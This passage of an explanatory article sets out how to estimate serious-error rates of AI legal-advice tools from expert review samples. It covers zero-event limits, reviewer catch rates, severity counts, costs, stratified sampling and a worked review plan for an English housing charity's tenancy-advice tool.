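The limit is deliberately pessimistic, not a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the limit to compare options. A tool with 100 clean reviews has a limit ten times as high as one with 1,000, but only because it has been reviewed less.

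Showing that a tool makes serious errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers takes about 3,000 reviewed answers with no serious errors. Even a tool with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of passing this test. A test that allows one serious error needs about 4,750 answers to support the same claim.

The Legal Aid Agency, which funds legal help in England and Wales, rates each law firm on only 12 randomly chosen case files. Its *Independent Peer Review Process Document* (2026) puts the confidence that the rating reflects the firm's overall quality at 97.5% or more. That confidence applies to the general standard of the firm's work, which is visible in most files. A sample of 12 can miss less common problems. Even if none of the 12 files contains a serious error, one in five of the firm's files could still contain one.

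The rule of three also assumes that errors are independent, and AI errors often aren't. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on about 100,000 variants of each of several school maths problems. On one problem, about 82% of one model's failures came from variants containing the fraction 2/7. A legal tool might similarly get nearly everything right except joint tenancies.

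Many answers to a few questions are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests. JudgmentBench contains 3,069 judgments but covers only 30 tasks. If a tool gave 100 good answers to each of 30 questions, those 3,000 reviews would not rule out consistent failure on up to 9.5% of other questions.

### Errors that reviewers miss

If reviewers catch only 70% of serious errors and report them in 2% of answers, the true rate is about 2% / 0.70 = 2.9%. The same correction applies when reviewers find no serious errors. The true rate could then still be as high as 4.3% after 100 reviews, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes nearly 4,300 reviews with no serious errors found.

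The calculation assumes that every reported error is real. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that also allows for false alarms. For error rates, it becomes:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If reviewers also wrongly report a serious error in 1% of sound answers, the estimate falls from 2.9% to (2 − 1) / (70 − 1) = 1.4%. When errors are rare, even a few false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate, so a second expert should confirm each reported serious error before it is counted.

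The catch rate is also an estimate. If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. An observed error rate of 2% would then give a corrected rate between 2.3% and 4.4%, before allowing for sampling error in the 2%. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval includes both kinds of uncertainty.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unreliable when the grader is weak. If a grader flags 30% of bad answers and 25% of good ones, the correction divides by the difference, which is only 0.05, so one extra percentage point in the reported rate raises the estimate by 20 points. *Catching One in Five* (2026) adds that if a checker misses most errors, a report of zero errors provides almost no information about the true rate without independent human data.

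### Averages and severity

Suppose reviewers score 100 answers from each of two tools. Tool A gets 90 points on each of 99 answers and zero on the last, which tells a tenant to move out because of a notice with no legal force. Tool B gets 85 points on every answer.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 89.1 | 85.0 |
| Serious errors (could cost the tenant her home or a legal right) | 1 | 0 |
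| Moderate errors (an adviser must correct them first) | 4 | 15 |
| Minor errors | 10 | 30 |

Tool A has the better average, but the average gives no sign of the disastrous answer, which shows up in the counts by severity. Those counts don't prove that Tool B is safer, because one serious error in 100 answers is compatible with rates up to about 4.7%, and zero errors in 100 are compatible with rates up to 3%. The charity would need more answers from both tools.

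*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is a good example from medicine of reporting errors by severity. It used 100 cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for written advice. For each case, specialists rated the possible actions by how much good or harm each would do, which let the researchers score any AI system's advice both for recommending harmful actions and for leaving out necessary ones. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, so a reviewer who checks only what the advice says would miss most of them.

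Wu and colleagues also scored a policy of doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. This comparison helps people decide what risk is acceptable. A 3% rate of serious errors would be alarming in a tool that replaces a good housing lawyer but might be an improvement for tenants who would otherwise get no advice.

The Legal Aid Agency's reviewers may lower an overall rating because of a few bad files, depending on how bad the work was and why. They don't simply average the file scores, which would let good work offset bad work. Their reports can also list major concerns separately from others.

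### What expert review costs

JudgmentBench took 242 hours of reviewing, which Yang and colleagues value at $48,500. Nobody paid that sum, because some of the lawyers worked for free. Yang and colleagues valued law-firm lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour and the others' at $125, an average of about $200. At that average, the 1,000 hours needed for 3,000 reviews would cost $200,000. The total would range from $125,000 if all the reviewers charged the lower rate to $1 million if they all charged the higher one.

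Twenty minutes per answer may be too little for difficult work. Yang and colleagues encouraged their lawyers to spend no more than that on each evaluation, and most spent far less. The Legal Aid Agency allows up to 14 hours to review 12 files and write the report, or 70 minutes per file. At that pace, 3,000 reviews would take 3,500 hours.

A reusable test requires expert time up front. The 413 questions in Legal Research Bench took roughly 1,650 attorney-hours to build, at about four hours each. PLawBench's 850 questions took about 2,550 hours, at three each. That work produced questions, reference answers and rubrics that a developer can reuse for every new version of a tool, at least until the law changes.

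### From the sample to real use

Everything so far applies only to answers like those in the sample. The most obvious way other answers can differ is in jurisdiction. Shi and colleagues built PLawBench entirely on Chinese law and describe this as a deliberate trade-off, because realistic legal tasks depend on local rules and procedures. A good result on PLawBench is therefore weak evidence about the quality of English tenancy advice.

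Results also vary within a country. In Legal Research Bench, the 13 models gave fully correct answers to 44.2% of health law questions on average, but to only 14.9% of family law questions. Drozdov and colleagues also found a lower rate on questions that required reconciling several authorities (20.4%) than on the others (29.9%). So a charity that tests its tool on simple deposit disputes will probably overestimate how well the tool handles a contested eviction.

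A correct legal answer can become a serious error on the day the law changes. Newham Council's *Renters’ Rights Act 2025* explains that England banned "no-fault" evictions under section 21 on 1 May 2026. Chorley Council's *Renters' Rights Act 2025* adds that valid notices served before that date could remain in force until 31 July, or until the court case ended. A tool tested in June therefore needed the date on which the landlord served the notice. Shi and colleagues found outdated or repealed statutes in the answers of five of the six models whose errors they analysed.

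Drozdov and colleagues dealt with this by giving a date for the answer whenever the law might change. Questions about whether a rule was still valid were then no harder than average. Reviewers need the date too; according to the Legal Aid Agency's *Updated peer review quality guides and criteria sheets*, its reviewers may need two criteria sheets for one sample, depending on the dates of the files.

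Expert reviews also become weaker evidence when the tool is updated, even if the underlying model stays the same. When Drozdov and colleagues removed the models' search tools, Claude Opus 4.8's share of fully correct answers fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. So reviews of a version that uses one search service are poor evidence about a version that uses another.

Real users also write differently from test designers. A tenant may be upset, leave out the date on the notice or say she has a lease when she is a lodger. For this reason, Shi and colleagues included vague and emotional stories with missing facts. Wu and colleagues had doctors write 1,000 variants of their cases, with changes that should not have affected the advice. Every model did worse on the variants. Kelsall and colleagues found that studies of legal AI often leave out the workplaces that would use it.

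People may not use good advice well either. Wu and colleagues gave the cases to 101 doctors. The doctors did better with AI help than without it, but they often left out useful recommendations the AI had made. If housing advisers will edit a tool's drafts, the reviewers should grade the edited versions too.

### Reviewing more of the risky answers

In a random sample, experts spend most of their time on routine answers. An evaluator can instead divide the answers into groups and review more from the risky ones, as long as the final calculation weights each group by its share of all answers.

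Suppose a tool writes 10,000 answers a month, 1,000 of them about evictions. Reviewers find one serious error in 100 routine answers and 12 in 200 eviction answers. Dividing 13 errors by 300 answers gives 4.3%, which is far too high for the tool as a whole, because two thirds of the sample concerns evictions. Weighting each group by its real share gives:

overall rate = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%

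The report should give the rates for both groups, because the 6% matters to a tenant facing eviction. The routine group also needs a large enough sample, since it makes up 90% of the tool's work. Even if reviewers had found no errors in its 100 answers, the group's true error rate could still have been as high as 3%.

Kim and colleagues automated this approach. A program learned which maths problems a model tended to fail, tested more of those, and then gave each failure less weight in proportion to how heavily it had oversampled that kind of problem. In the best case, this cut the number of model runs needed by a factor of 156. Legal reviews are unlikely to save as much, because the program could check thousands of maths answers automatically while learning which problems to test. But in legal reviews too, every kind of answer must have some chance of selection, or the weighted rate will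 leave out errors nobody thought to look for.

Reviews of human lawyers in England and Wales give priority to riskier firms, but the University of Strathclyde's *The Peer Review Process* notes that they also include a random selection. Reviewers don't know why a firm was chosen, so they can't start out expecting bad work.

### Review after launch

Garfield.Law, which helps businesses recover unpaid debts, was the first purely AI-based law firm authorised by the SRA, the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales. The regulator required closer oversight of claims during the launch phase and barred the system from proposing case law. The founder, Philip Young, told the Law Gazette that he was checking every output himself, which won't be possible if the business grows much. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that he plans to move to "risk-based sampling" once he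 is confident in the results.

Expert review of a sample of documents shows how often the tool makes mistakes. It doesn't protect clients whose documents nobody reads, which would take a careful check of every document.

Sampling can also be slow to detect a problem. Suppose a firm reviews 50 random answers a week and an update raises the rate of serious errors to 5%. The first week's sample has a 92% chance of including a serious error. If the rate rises to only 1%, that chance is 39%, and it takes about six weeks for the chance of catching at least one to reach 95%. Complaints can reveal some errors sooner, but only those that clients notice. After a major update, a firm should therefore go back to checking everything for a while.

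### A review plan for tenancy advice

A hypothetical housing charity in England is testing a tool that drafts advice for private renters. The charity handles 5,000 enquiries a year, 20% of them about evictions. It wants to send the drafts without a lawyer reading each one, provided that fewer than 1% contain a serious error, meaning one that could make a tenant lose her home, a legal right or more than a month's rent. That limit would still allow nearly 50 such drafts a year, so the trustees have to decide beforehand whether they can accept this, given how many of these tenants get no advice now.

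The charity recruits eight housing lawyers who practise in England and advise private renters under the 2026 rules, and a senior housing lawyer to settle disputes. None of them works for the charity or the vendor, and all get a flat fee. The Legal Aid Agency requires its reviewers' own work to be rated above basic competence, and the charity could ask for similar proof.

A coordinator who does no grading randomly samples 300 eviction enquiries and 300 others from the past six months, because enquiries from before May 2026 would mostly test the wrong law. The coordinator removes personal details but keeps the spelling mistakes and missing facts. Some enquiries will come from lodgers or social tenants, whom the new rules don't usually cover, according to North Northamptonshire Council's *Renters’ Rights Act 2025 for tenants*. The tool should identify these cases. The version that tenants would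 use answers each enquiry once.

To blind the reviewers, the coordinator mixes in 100 answers by the charity's human advisers and puts all the answers into the same template. Reviewers don't know who wrote each answer or how many errors would make the tool fail. The human answers are too few to measure the rate of a rare error, but they make it harder for reviewers to assume that every answer is AI-written.

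**Planted errors.** The coordinator has a separate housing lawyer insert one serious error into each of another 60 answers. At least half of these errors are omissions, such as a missing deadline, because omissions were so common among the severe errors in the medical study. If the reviewers catch at least 54 of the 60, the charity can be 95% confident that their catch rate for such errors is at least 80%.

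Two lawyers read each of the 760 texts separately. If either reports a serious error, the senior lawyer decides whether it is a serious error or defensible advice. A planted error counts as caught only if the senior lawyer also confirms it, because the senior lawyer can be wrong too. At 20 minutes per reading, the work takes about 507 hours, or 63 per reviewer, plus the senior lawyer's time. At JudgmentBench's average rate, those 507 hours would cost about $101,000.

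The tool passes if the 600 real answers contain no confirmed serious error and the reviewers catch enough of the planted ones. With a clean sample, the upper limit on the overall rate of serious errors is 0.8%, because the worst case is a 1% error rate in the ordinary enquiries, which make up 80% of the total. Dividing 0.8% by the reviewers' 80% catch rate, to allow for errors they miss, raises the limit to 1%. This figure combines two results that each have 95% confidence, so the charity can claim only 90% confidence in it.

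The review stops at the first confirmed serious error in the tool's answers, which saves money when the tool is bad. A tool that makes a serious error in 1 of 20 answers on average has a 95% chance of making one in the first 60. But even a tool that makes one in 1,000 would fail a 600-answer review about 45% of the time. The charity could allow one error by planning for about 950 answers instead, but it has to decide this before the review starts.

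If the tool fails, the vendor can fix it and try again with new enquiries. These attempts need counting, because a tool just above the limit has about a 5% chance of passing each time and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. A pass is no longer valid once the vendor changes the model or the relevant law changes, as it will when the government extends the new rights to housing association tenants.

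**Disclosure.** The published report should include:

- the tool's version, settings and search sources, and the date of the answers
- the reviewers' qualifications, fees and conflicts of interest
- how the coordinator drew the enquiries, and which ones were left out and why
- the number of errors by severity, separately for eviction and other enquiries, with the weighted overall rate and its upper limit
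- how many planted errors of each kind the reviewers caught, and how many false alarms they raised
- the reviewers' original verdicts and the senior lawyer's reasons for overruling any of them
- every earlier attempt, including those that the charity stopped early
- the uses that the review doesn't cover, such as advice on Scottish or Welsh law
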